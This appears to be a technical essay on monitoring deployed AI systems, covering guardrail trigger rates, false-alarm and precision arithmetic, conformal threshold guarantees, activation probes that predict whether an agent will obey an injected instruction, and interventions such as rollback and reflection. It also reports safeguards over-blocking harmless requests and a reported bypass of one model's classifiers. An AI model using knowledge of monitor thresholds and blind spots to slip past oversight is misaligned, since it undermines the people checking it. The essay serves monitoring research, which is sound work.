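The trigger rate depends partly on the company's own choices. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it rerouted requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 if its classifiers associated them with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model. It said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had tuned them to be cautious, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

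That is a hundred times the earlier system's 0.05%, but part of the gap comes from counting sessions instead of requests. If each request in a 30-request session has an independent 0.17% chance of triggering the safeguards, about 5% of sessions will trigger them.

The same model's trigger rate differed with different traffic. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested the model before its launch, the model fell back to Opus on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Those tasks measure economically useful work, and nobody was trying to misuse the model.

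Users noticed the misfires. Fortune (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, describing the safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Two changes to the classifiers then pushed the rate in opposite directions. Anthropic suspended the model on June 12, after the US government imposed export controls in response to a report that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Access returned on July 1. Three days later, an article on a Russian security news site, *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру. «Восставшая из пепла» Claude Fable 5 разочаровала пользователей* (Antipov, 2026), reported that the updated model was blocking programmers'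 requests that posed no real threat.

The second change came in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had blocked almost all biology queries at launch. It rewrote the classifier's rules to permit more harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Biology fallbacks would therefore drop steeply in August even if users were asking the same questions as before.

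The way Fable's safeguards work also makes a simple count of flags noisier. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks also read files, web search results and the model's memory, so they can react to text the user never typed. If the user switches back to Fable while the original request is still in the conversation, the same request may trigger the safeguards again. If every troublesome request caused three flags, the standard deviation of a daily count of 5,895 flags would be about 133 instead of 77. Counting each affected conversation once would avoid this.

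### Finding the cause of a rise

To learn what a rise in the trigger rate means, someone has to check which of the guardrail's decisions were correct. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe in *Persona Guardrail* how Uber does this for the guardrails on its customer-facing agents. They warn that the rates at which a guardrail allows and blocks "are not themselves estimates of false-positive or false-negative rates".

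The easiest first step is to review a random sample of flagged conversations. On the normal day in the table, 15% of flags are correct. That share rises to 27% if harm doubles and falls to 13% if the false-positive rate rises to 0.6%. In a sample of 200 flags, a reviewer would expect about 53 correct ones in the first case and about 26 in the second. Each count has a standard deviation of 5 or 6, so 200 reviews would usually distinguish the two.

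The same review would miss the problem if harmful conversations doubled while the guardrail's detection rate halved, because 15% of flags would still be correct. The change would show up in the conversations that the guardrail let through, but finding it would take a lot of reading. Among 10,000 of these, a reviewer would expect to find about one harmful conversation on a normal day and 11 after the change.

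Uber reduces the work by having a stronger model review the conversations first. This model is told what the agent is supposed to do but not what the guardrail decided, since that might influence its own decision. People then review the cases where the stronger model and the guardrail disagree, and a sample of those where they agree, since both could be wrong in the same way. Pal and colleagues report that Uber's guardrails block fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions and let through fewer than 2% of those they should block.

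Fixed test prompts can also isolate changes in the guardrail, because the prompts stay the same while users change. If detection fell from 90% to 45%, the guardrail would flag about 90 of 200 harmful prompts instead of about 180. The website tianpan.co suggests running such a set every few minutes. Small changes in the false-positive rate are harder to see. If the rate rose from 0.5% to 0.6% between two versions of a filter, the new version would flag only about ten more of 10,000 harmless prompts. Fixed prompts also provide little information about kinds of misuse that nobody thought to include.

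Once an operator has measured *d* and *f*, the formula for the trigger rate can be turned around to estimate the harmful share:

$$\pi = \frac{r-f}{d-f}.$$

With 6,790 flags, this gives (0.00679 − 0.005) / (0.9 − 0.005) = 0.002, which is the correct doubled share. But the estimate is very sensitive to *f* when harm is rare. If the false-positive rate were 0.52% on a normal day and the operator believed it was 0.50%, the estimate would be about 22% too high. Measuring *f* with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points would take roughly 124,000 harmless prompts. For rare harms, reviewing flags is more practical.

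When failures are more common, as wrong answers often are, an operator can estimate the failure rate directly from a few human labels and many automatic ones. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes software for doing this on, for example, weekly samples of traffic. In the basic version, a model judges a large sample of *N* conversations, people label a small sample of *n*, and the difference between their labels and the model's corrects the overall estimate:

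$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - m_j),$$

where *m* is the model's verdict and *h* the human's, each 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model marks 3.0% of 10,000 answers as failures. On 500 answers that people also labelled, it marked 3.4% and they marked 2.4%. The corrected estimate is 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0%.

The software raises an alarm when its lower confidence bound on the failure rate exceeds a limit chosen in advance. The bound accounts for repeated checking, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set level however long the operator monitors the service. The two-standard-deviation rule doesn't account for repeated checking. If daily rates followed a bell curve around a stable average, it would raise a false alarm about once every 44 days.

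*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested this kind of monitor on a small model that answered questions. Partway through, the researchers began adding questions that the model couldn't answer correctly. The monitor raised the alarm sooner with automatic labels than with human labels alone, and sooner still with a more accurate judge. The alarm came after the failures had begun, but it could still warn of those that would follow if nobody fixed the problem.

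Comparing trigger rates across model versions helps to separate a change in the guardrail from a change in the users. Suppose an operator randomly keeps 5% of traffic on the old version after an update. If flags rise on both versions, the users have probably changed, but if they rise only on the new one, the update is the likely cause. On the million-conversation service, the old version would get 50,000 conversations and about 295 flags a day, with a standard deviation of 17. A rise of 0.1 percentage points would add 50 flags a day, which is enough to notice within a day or two. Before a new guardrail policy takes effect, Uber runs it in the background on sampled traffic and examines where its decisions differ from the active policy's.

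The trigger rate can also change when different people use the service or when they ask about different topics. According to Anthropic's help page, as of September 2026, false-positive rates were lower for its biology, copying and AI-development classifiers than for its other categories. An influx of security professionals could therefore raise the overall rate without any increase in misuse. If most of the extra flags come from a few dozen accounts, deliberate misuse is more likely, and reviewers can read those accounts' conversations.

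Each breakdown also adds rates that can cross an alert threshold by chance. With 20 independent groups and the two-standard-deviation rule, an operator would get a false alert about every other day. It is safer to use the groups to investigate a rise already confirmed in the overall rate, or to set a stricter threshold for each group.

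## How many false alarms does a useful warning cost?

Many of the experiments so far have allowed a false-alarm rate of 5% or 10%. In a service that mostly works, healthy runs far outnumber failing ones, so at these rates false alarms can outnumber the alarms from real failures.

### From the base rate to precision

Let $\pi$ be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. As in the formula for the trigger rate, correct alarms come from a share $\pi d$ of all runs and false alarms from a share $(1-\pi)f$. Precision is therefore

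$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose 1% of runs fail, and a monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 fail and the monitor flags 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 runs that succeed. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or 14%, are correct. The table shows how this changes with the base rate and the false-alarm rate, with detection fixed at 80%.

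| Runs that fail | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms per 10,000 runs | False alarms per 10,000 runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 1% | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 8 | 100 | 7.4% |

The same formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{d}{f}.$$

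With a 1% base rate, the odds of failure before an alarm are 1 to 99. The monitor's ratio of detection rate to false-alarm rate, *d*/*f*, is 80/5, or 16, so the odds after an alarm are 16 to 99. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% makes this ratio five times as large, while raising detection from 80% to 100% increases it by only a quarter. When failures are rare, developers therefore gain much more precision by reducing false alarms than by catching the failures the monitor still misses.

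Alarms raised after a failure has begun also count toward precision, and many alarms in the PREWARN test came that late. If half of the 80 correct alarms above came before the failure began, only 40 of the 575 alarms, or 7%, would be early warnings.

### When is an alarm worth raising?

A precision of 14% may be excellent or useless, depending on what the alarm sets in motion. Let *c* be the cost of a false alarm and *b* the value of a caught failure. If a run has a chance *p* of failing, raising an alarm gains *pb* on average and costs (1 − *p*)*c*. The gain is larger when

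$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

Suppose a false alarm wastes $2 of a reviewer's time and a caught failure saves $48. An alarm is then worth raising whenever the chance of failure is above 2/50, or 4%. If the alarm halts the run instead, and halting a healthy run costs $20, the chance has to be above 20/68, or about 29%. An alarm that is right 14% of the time would justify a review but not a halt.

The value *b* is the average gain from a correct alarm, so it is smaller if stepping in often fails to rescue the run. The chance of failure *p* has to be a real probability. A probe score of 0.3 can be treated as a 30% chance of failure only if someone has checked that runs with that score fail 30% of the time.

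Medical statisticians use the same rule in reverse. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. A 20% risk is odds of 1 to 4, so he must consider a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. An operator who can't put a price on a failure may still be able to answer the equivalent question of how many healthy runs they would interrupt to catch one bad one.

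The answer allows a simple score for a whole monitor, called net benefit. If $p_t$ is the chance of failure at which an alarm becomes worthwhile and *n* is the number of runs,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{correct alarms}}{n} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

At $p_t$ = 20%, each false alarm cancels a quarter of a correct one. If 1% of runs fail, the monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate catches 80 failures and raises 495 false alarms per 10,000 runs. Its score is 80 − 495/4, or about −44, so the operator would be better off without it. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the score is +55. To break even, a caught failure has to be worth at least 6.2 false alarms at the 5% rate and 1.2 at the 1% rate. If 0.1% of runs fail, it has to be worth 62 at the 5% rate.

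A monitor can have a positive net benefit and still raise alarms that it shouldn't. Precision is an average over all alarms, and runs that barely cross the threshold are usually less likely to fail than runs far above it. If precision is 14% and the break-even chance of failure is 10%, the runs closest to the threshold may well have less than a 10% chance of failing. Raising the threshold would then increase the net benefit.

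Another way to reduce false alarms is to have the first alarm trigger only a second, more careful check. Suppose this check flags 90% of the failing runs and 5% of the healthy ones it receives. It would keep 72 of the 80 correct alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones, for a precision of 74%. It would run on fewer than 6% of all runs, so it could use a large model. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the second check is more likely to flag the same healthy runs that the first one wrongly flagged, more false alarms will remain.

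### Repeated checks

A monitor that checks an agent after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm on the same task. If each of *n* checks on a healthy task has an independent chance *p* of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a false-alarm rate of 5% per check becomes 23% per task with five checks, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. If 1% of tasks fail and each task is checked ten times, only about 2.5% of flagged tasks would be real failures, even if the monitor caught every failure. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% per task with ten checks would require a rate of 0.5% per check.

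Checks on the same task are rarely independent, because an unusual but healthy task may look suspicious at every step. If each of ten checks has a 5% false-alarm rate, the share of healthy tasks that set off at least one false alarm can range from 5%, if the same tasks set off all ten checks, to 50%, if no task sets off more than one. An operator who knows only the per-step rate, and not how the checks are related, therefore can't calculate how many healthy tasks the monitor will interrupt.

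It is better to measure the task as a whole. The operator records the highest score that each healthy task reaches and sets the threshold from those maximums, which accounts for any dependence between the checks.

What counts as one task depends on who handles the alarms. Gao points out that an agent may attempt the same request several times. If the same reviewer receives all the alarms from those attempts, the request and its retries should count as one task. A threshold set on single attempts would interrupt that reviewer more often than planned.

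### How to set a threshold with a guarantee

If a threshold is chosen to flag no more than 5% of a sample of healthy runs, its true false-alarm rate will still be above 5% about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, found this in a test on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with about 500 cases that should not set off an alarm. Some samples contain fewer high-scoring healthy cases than usual by chance, which makes the threshold too low. Cross-validation, which repeats the measurement on different parts of the sample, didn't solve the problem.

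Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, add a small correction. Suppose the operator has *n* healthy runs and a candidate threshold flags *k* of them. For alarms, their rule accepts the threshold if

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm budget. The extra 1 on top treats the next healthy run as if it were already a false alarm.

The rule works because, if the next healthy run comes from the same source as the other *n*, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. With 100 calibration runs and a budget of 5%, the rule allows four false alarms, so the threshold is the fifth-highest score. The next healthy run exceeds it with probability 5/101, or 4.95%. With fewer than 19 healthy runs, no threshold meets a 5% budget, because even *k* = 0 gives a false-alarm probability above 1/20.

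This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. With the set they actually collected, the true false-alarm rate may be higher than guaranteed. If that set contains 100 healthy runs, the true rate would typically be between about 3% and 7%.

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) provides a stronger guarantee. The operator chooses a confidence level, such as 95%, and calculates an upper bound on the true false-alarm rate at each threshold. The operator accepts a threshold only if its bound is within the false-alarm limit. At 95% confidence, at most one calibration set in 20 will produce a threshold whose true false-alarm rate exceeds that limit.

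The stronger promise takes more data, and the minimum for a 5% limit at 95% confidence is 59 independent healthy cases. To see why, suppose the true false-alarm rate is exactly 5%. The chance that *n* independent healthy cases produce no false alarm is $0.95^n$, which is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. After 58 cases without an alarm, a rate above 5% is still slightly too plausible to rule out at 95% confidence. After 59, the operator can rule it out. For a limit $\alpha$ and an accepted risk $\delta$ of breaking it, the minimum is

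$$n \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

A 10% limit on missed cases needs a sample of 29 cases, a 5% limit needs 59, and a 1% limit needs 299. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) describes a medical data set with only 31 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer, which was too few for a 5% limit.

The number of healthy cases needed also depends on how the bound is calculated. The simplest formula in Bates and colleagues' paper, included for illustration, would need about 600 for the same limit. For yes-or-no outcomes such as false alarms, they recommend an exact binomial calculation, which gives the minimum of 59.

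The table shows how many false alarms each method allows among the calibration runs for a 5% limit.

| Healthy runs | Flag no more than 5% of the sample | Conformal risk control | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 0 | no valid threshold |
| 59 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 372 | 18 | 17 | 11 |

With 100 runs, the extra confidence requires a much stricter threshold, which will probably miss more failures. With several hundred runs, the methods differ less.

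Both guarantees assume that future healthy runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. A new kind of customer or a model update can break that assumption. In one test above, a model update raised a probe's false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%. The high-confidence version also needs cases to be independent, so ten attempts at one task don't count as ten independent cases.

The guarantee covers only the overall false-alarm rate, so one group of users may get far more false alarms than another. It also does not ensure that the monitor catches failures, since a monitor that never fires meets any limit on false alarms.

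An operator also can't simply use these methods to guarantee precision, for example that half of all alarms will be right. The methods require a quantity that never gets worse as the threshold becomes stricter, such as the false-alarm rate. Precision can get worse, because a stricter threshold can remove more correct alarms than false ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a quantity lacks this property, the true error can be almost as bad as the worst possible value.

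### Guaranteed thresholds on answers and conversations

Schirmer and colleagues tried both kinds of guarantee on language models. For mathematics, they took their signal from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a separate verifier trained to judge whether each step of a solution is correct. They set the monitor's single threshold using whole solutions, so the guarantee accounted for repeated checks.

They compared these single thresholds with e-valuator, a more elaborate method. At each step, it estimates how many times more typical the scores so far are of wrong solutions than of correct ones. For a 5% false-alarm budget, one version raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 20. Another version sets the limit using a separate set of correct solutions.

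The single thresholds kept false alarms within every budget tested. The first version of e-valuator exceeded the 5% and 10% budgets on Mistral's solutions. Its guarantee depends on knowing the ratio exactly, but in practice it has to estimate it from data. The e-valuators caught more wrong solutions than the single thresholds but raised their alarms much later. Conformal risk control caught more wrong solutions than the stricter high-confidence threshold, as expected from the arithmetic.

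The choice of signal made a bigger difference. A 7-billion-parameter verifier is about as large as the Mistral model it was checking, and has to run at every step. Mistral's own log-probabilities take almost no extra compute, so Schirmer and colleagues used the lowest one in each step as an alternative. With the false-alarm rate limited to about 30%, the verifier caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions and the log-probabilities caught about half. Random alarms at the same rate would have caught 30%. Measures that use the probabilities of all possible tokens did no better than the log-probabilities.

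A false-alarm rate of 30% would be intolerable in most services, but here it hardly affects precision, because Mistral gets 74% of these problems wrong. About 90% of the verifier's alarms would be right, as would 83% of those based on log-probabilities. If a model got only 10% of its answers wrong, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of 25% for the verifier and 16% for the log-probabilities. (Schirmer and colleagues compared the two signals only on Mistral, so the second pair of figures is hypothetical.)

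They also tested the monitors on harmful output. In one data set, people tried to get harmful answers from a model over several turns, and Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, scored the conversation after each turn. Its detection rate levelled off below 80%. In the other, FineHarm, a small model trained to detect harm token by token caught nearly every harmful answer, but it had been trained on examples from the same data set, an advantage few deployed monitors have. False alarms stayed within budget on both data sets, so the guarantee held even when the signal was mediocre.

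Operators can instead guarantee a limit on the share of failures that the monitor misses. Schirmer and colleagues did this on the mathematics problems and kept missed failures within the limit, but low limits produced many false alarms, especially on Claude's solutions. This approach requires calibrating on failures, which are harder to collect. A 5% limit on misses at 95% confidence requires at least 59 failing runs. If 1% of runs fail, operators would have to label about 5,900 runs to find that many.

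Their monitor uses the same threshold at every step, even though a verifier's scores may naturally drift as a solution gets longer. They suggest a separate threshold for each step as future work. They also warn that the monitor is vulnerable to any deliberate attack that works on its verifier.

### A high AUROC and no detections

Gao tested how well activation probes work once an operator has to choose a threshold. One experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads a tool result that contains an attacker's instruction. Just after a Qwen2.5-7B agent read the tool result, and before its next action, a probe used its activations to predict whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal.

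The agent attempted each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of its safe attempts, and as a detection if it flagged any of its unsafe ones. In the test, 75 cases had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 had both.

One probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts. It caught none of the 38 unsafe cases when its threshold was set for a 5% false-alarm budget, and four when it was set for 10%. It raised no false alarms at either setting, so both thresholds were stricter than necessary on these cases.

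AUROC reflects the whole ranking, but when few false alarms are allowed, the threshold depends only on the highest-scoring healthy runs. Suppose 6% of healthy runs score higher than every failing run, and the other 94% score lower than every failing run. AUROC is then 0.94, but a threshold that flags at most 5% of healthy runs has to be above every failing run's score, so it catches no failures. In Gao's test, the threshold also had to allow for the highest of up to ten scores in each case, while the AUROC compared single attempts.

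By contrast, a probe on the last token of the request, a monitor that used the visible text, and a combination of the two all raised more false alarms than intended. With thresholds meant for 10% false alarms, the probe flagged 18.7% of the cases with a safe attempt and the other two flagged 20%. The three monitors caught 20 to 22 of the 38 unsafe cases. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because the probe would have had this many false alarms only about 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. The two sets involved different user tasks, which was apparently enough to break the guarantee.

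Gao also found that false alarms were concentrated in the benchmark tasks involving the messaging app Slack. At the 5% setting, the text monitor's false-alarm rate was 14% on those tasks, compared with 2.7% overall.

In a second experiment, on agents using business software through a web browser, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, but Gao had only 23 independent healthy cases for calibration. That was too few to set a threshold that would keep the false-alarm rate under either 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, so the monitor never fired. Reporting this as a false-alarm rate of zero would be misleading.

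Probes did help in the other two settings, which were recognising high-stakes requests and predicting whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request. The table compares a monitor that uses only the text with one that also uses a probe.

| Task | Budget | Detection: text only | Detection: text and probe | False alarms: text only | False alarms: text and probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 5% | 38% | 64% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
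| High-stakes requests | 10% | 67% | 74% | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 5% | 61% | 72% | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| Refusals | 10% | 74% | 78% | 11.8% | 9.1% |

The gains are largest at the tighter 5% setting, where they matter most for rare failures. For high-stakes requests, the gain at 10% could be due to chance. Some of the refusal test's requests also appeared in the training data, but on the 762 that didn't, adding the probe still raised detection from 62% to 71% at the 5% setting. The two tasks are identifying high-stakes requests and predicting whether the model will decline a request, so neither involves predicting a failure.

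The zero out of 38 is limited evidence. Gao set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases before the test and labels the result as having insufficient support. Catching none of 38 cases is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. The experiment covers one 7-billion-parameter model and one kind of attack, and the probe with the AUROC of 0.92 was a secondary choice in the plan.

Counting ten attempts as one case also makes the test harsher than a deployment in which the agent tries once. When Gao repeated the analysis with one attempt per case, the results depended heavily on which attempt it used. Only four of the ten attempts left enough healthy cases for a 5% threshold, and with those the text monitor's detection rate ranged from 5% to 36%.

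Training a probe specifically for low false-alarm rates can improve it, but the approach isn't reliable yet. When Gao tried this for refusals at the 10% setting, detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, so a developer choosing by AUROC would have rejected the better monitor. But a version aimed at the 5% setting cut detection from 72% to 57%.

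### Hospital alerts for sepsis

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the Epic Sepsis Model, a predictive alarm that hospitals have used on a large scale. Of the 38,455 hospital stays studied, 7% involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. These counts imply a precision of about 12%.

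The falling AUROC values mentioned earlier come from *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), which covered 77,582 hospital stays. Detection and precision fell in the same way.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
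| Before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these stays, so alerts on randomly chosen patients would also have had a precision of about 5%. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise after a doctor had already become concerned.

A revised version of the model has largely fixed the timing problem. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC values of 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems, and 0.80 to 0.90 when counting only predictions made before staff acted. But because sepsis is rare, precision was only 13% to 26% with thresholds set to catch 60% of cases. Those thresholds ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a threshold copied from elsewhere could have been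 far off.

The burden also depends on what counts as one alarm. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found six false alerts for every correct one when they counted patients, and 24 when they counted individual predictions. Many hospitals mute the alarm for some hours after it fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think early false alarms silenced later alerts for patients who were about to develop sepsis.

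## Does acting on an alarm improve the outcome?

Even a correct alarm helps only if the response to it changes how the run ends. The usual responses differ in the harm they do when the alarm is false.

| Response | What it can do for a failing run | What it costs a healthy run |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Save the remaining compute or prevent further harm | The whole result |
| Restart | Give the task a fresh attempt | The work so far, and perhaps a success that the new attempt won't repeat |
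| Ask the model to reflect | Correct a bad step and keep the earlier work | Extra model calls, and sometimes a correct step |
| Hand over to another model | Help, if the other model is better at this task | The price of a second model, which may do worse |
| Call a person | Bring in knowledge the model lacks | The person's time and a delay |

In their survey of uncertainty in agents, Lin and colleagues argue that a controller needs to know the "intervention advantage", meaning how much acting now would change the outcome. A run that is almost certain to fail can have an intervention advantage of zero if nothing would save it.

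### The break-even condition

Suppose a share *p* of the runs that set off an alarm would fail if left alone. The intervention rescues a failing run with chance *r* and spoils a healthy one with chance *d*. Among the runs with an alarm, the success rate changes by

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

With *r* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.1, more than 25% of alarms have to be right for the intervention to rescue more runs than it spoils. For the monitor in the previous section, with 1% of runs failing and a 5% false-alarm rate, 14% were right. Intervening on its 575 alarms per 10,000 runs would rescue 24 runs and spoil about 50. With a 1% false-alarm rate, 45% of its alarms were right, and intervening would still rescue 24 runs but spoil only 10.

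The condition counts only successes gained and lost. A person who reviews a run without interrupting it rarely turns a success into a failure, so *d* is close to zero and the main drawback is the reviewer's time. Stopping a run has an *r* of zero, so it cannot raise the success rate and has to be justified by the compute it saves or the harm it prevents.

### An accurate critic that lowers success

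Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested what happens when an accurate monitor can interrupt an agent. They trained a small language model, the critic, to predict at each step whether the agent will fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on 1,372 held-out samples from only 21 tasks.

When the critic's estimated chance of failure was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again (a rollback) or left the action in place and added a warning that failure was likely. The system could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions.

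On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, no version of the intervention raised any agent's success rate. On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, every version lowered it. MiniMax-M2.1 fell the most, from 47% to 17% even with the least harmful version. Interventions helped slightly on ALFWorld's household tasks, where the agents mostly failed anyway. The largest gain was 2.8 percentage points, for Qwen-3-8B.

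Vasudev and colleagues apply the break-even condition to all runs, with or without an alarm. Here *p* is the failure rate without intervention, *r* is the share of all failures that intervention turns into successes, and *d* is the share of all successes that it turns into failures. The table uses these definitions for rollback. The HotPotQA values of *r* and *d* are calculated from the success rates with no critic, with the real critic and with a hypothetical perfect critic.

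| Agent and task | Failure rate | *r* | *d* | Break-even failure rate | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, HotPotQA | 43% | 18% | 18% | 49% | −2.3 |
| GLM-4.7, HotPotQA | 30% | 16% | 9% | 36% | −1.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.1, HotPotQA | 36% | 11% | 46% | 81% | −25.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B, ALFWorld pilot | 89% | 12% | 56% | 82% | +4.7 |

Vasudev and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than how the agent responds to interruption, because *d* in this version includes the critic's false alarms. With a perfect critic, which would never interrupt a healthy run, MiniMax would gain 4 points instead of losing 25.5. But even a perfect critic would add only 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA, because most failing runs fail again after a rollback. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would add 7 to 11 points.

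Nearly all the damage came from interventions on the agent's first two steps, in runs where it would have succeeded immediately. After a rollback, the agent often abandoned a correct answer and began an unnecessary search, which set off further alarms. Replacing the generic warning with a specific explanation written by the agent's own model raised success on HotPotQA from 50% to 54% for Qwen but lowered it from 37% to 25% for MiniMax.

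Interrupting the agent did not raise its success rate in one comparison on 100 HotPotQA questions, even when the high-AUROC critic chose when to interrupt. Qwen succeeded 57% of the time without interruptions, 51% with the critic's interruptions and 49% with equally frequent random ones. A rule that allowed interventions only after the fifth step reached 53%. With so few questions, differences of two or three points could be chance.

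Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention, to estimate *p*, *r* and *d* before deployment. Their ALFWorld pilot correctly predicted a gain. However, an agent that succeeds 11% of the time completes five or six of 50 tasks, which leaves very few successes from which to estimate how often the intervention spoils one. Results also vary between runs of the same task, so some apparent rescues and spoiled runs would occur without any intervention.

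### Reflection on uncertain steps

Letting an agent reconsider before it acts has worked better. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the agent states its confidence in each proposed action and explains its doubts. If confidence is below a threshold, usually 0.85, the system holds the action and prompts the model to address those doubts. It then generates three alternatives and chooses the action with the best combination of agreement and stated confidence. The agent's confidence and explanations stay in its memory for later steps.

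The method raised success from 63.6% to 74.3% on ALFWorld and from 29.3% to 42.9% on WebShop, a simulated online store. On ALFWorld, reflecting at every step reached 66.4%, and voting among six proposed actions at each step reached 69.5%. The method completed about seven more of the 140 tasks than voting did, a difference that could be partly luck.

Zhang and colleagues also compared outcomes task by task. On ALFWorld, the percentages correspond to 20 tasks rescued out of the 51 that the ordinary agent failed, and 5 spoiled out of the 89 that it completed. That gives an *r* of 39%, a *d* of 6% and a break-even failure rate of 13%, well below the agent's actual failure rate of 36%.

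These figures are far better than those for rollback on the same benchmark, probably partly because the agent considers a specific doubt and can still choose its original action, whereas after a rollback it knows only that something may be wrong. The experiments also used different models and allowed 50 steps instead of 15, so the kind of intervention may not explain the whole difference.

Reflection can still spoil a correct step. In one run, the agent had found the pen it needed, but its confidence was slightly too low, which triggered reflection. It then considered whether the pen was a pencil, went to look in a drawer and ran out of steps.

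Reflection also tends to raise the agent's confidence, sometimes most in runs that fail. An agent that has convinced itself a bad plan is good will report high confidence, so a monitor that relies on that confidence will not raise an alarm.

The triggers also fired often. In a test of different thresholds, the best setting triggered reflection on 77% of steps and reached 92% success. A lower threshold triggered it on 35% of steps and reached 87%, so most of the benefit was available with fewer than half as many reflections.

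### Restarting after the agent has finished

Another approach is to let the agent finish and use its final confidence to decide whether to try again. Ou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseConf*, developed this method for web research:

1. The agent completes the task and states its confidence in the answer, from 0 to 100.
2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the system returns the answer.
3. Otherwise the agent starts again. In one version, the system shows it the earlier low-confidence answers and asks for a different one.
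4. After ten attempts without a confident answer, the system returns the answer with the highest confidence.

On BrowseComp, this version raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b from 33.8% to 54.5%, with an average of 3.9 attempts per question. A majority vote among ten attempts reached 47.5%, and a vote weighted by confidence reached 52.2%. The model answered 70.3% of the questions correctly at least once in ten attempts, so retrying could correct many of its failures.

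The method doesn't always beat a majority vote. With DeepSeek-V3.1 on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, it scored 54.3%, compared with 59.9% for the vote. Asking the agent for a different answer hurts when its first one was right. Restarting without showing the agent its earlier answers scored 59.2% on those questions, using about a third as many attempts as the vote.

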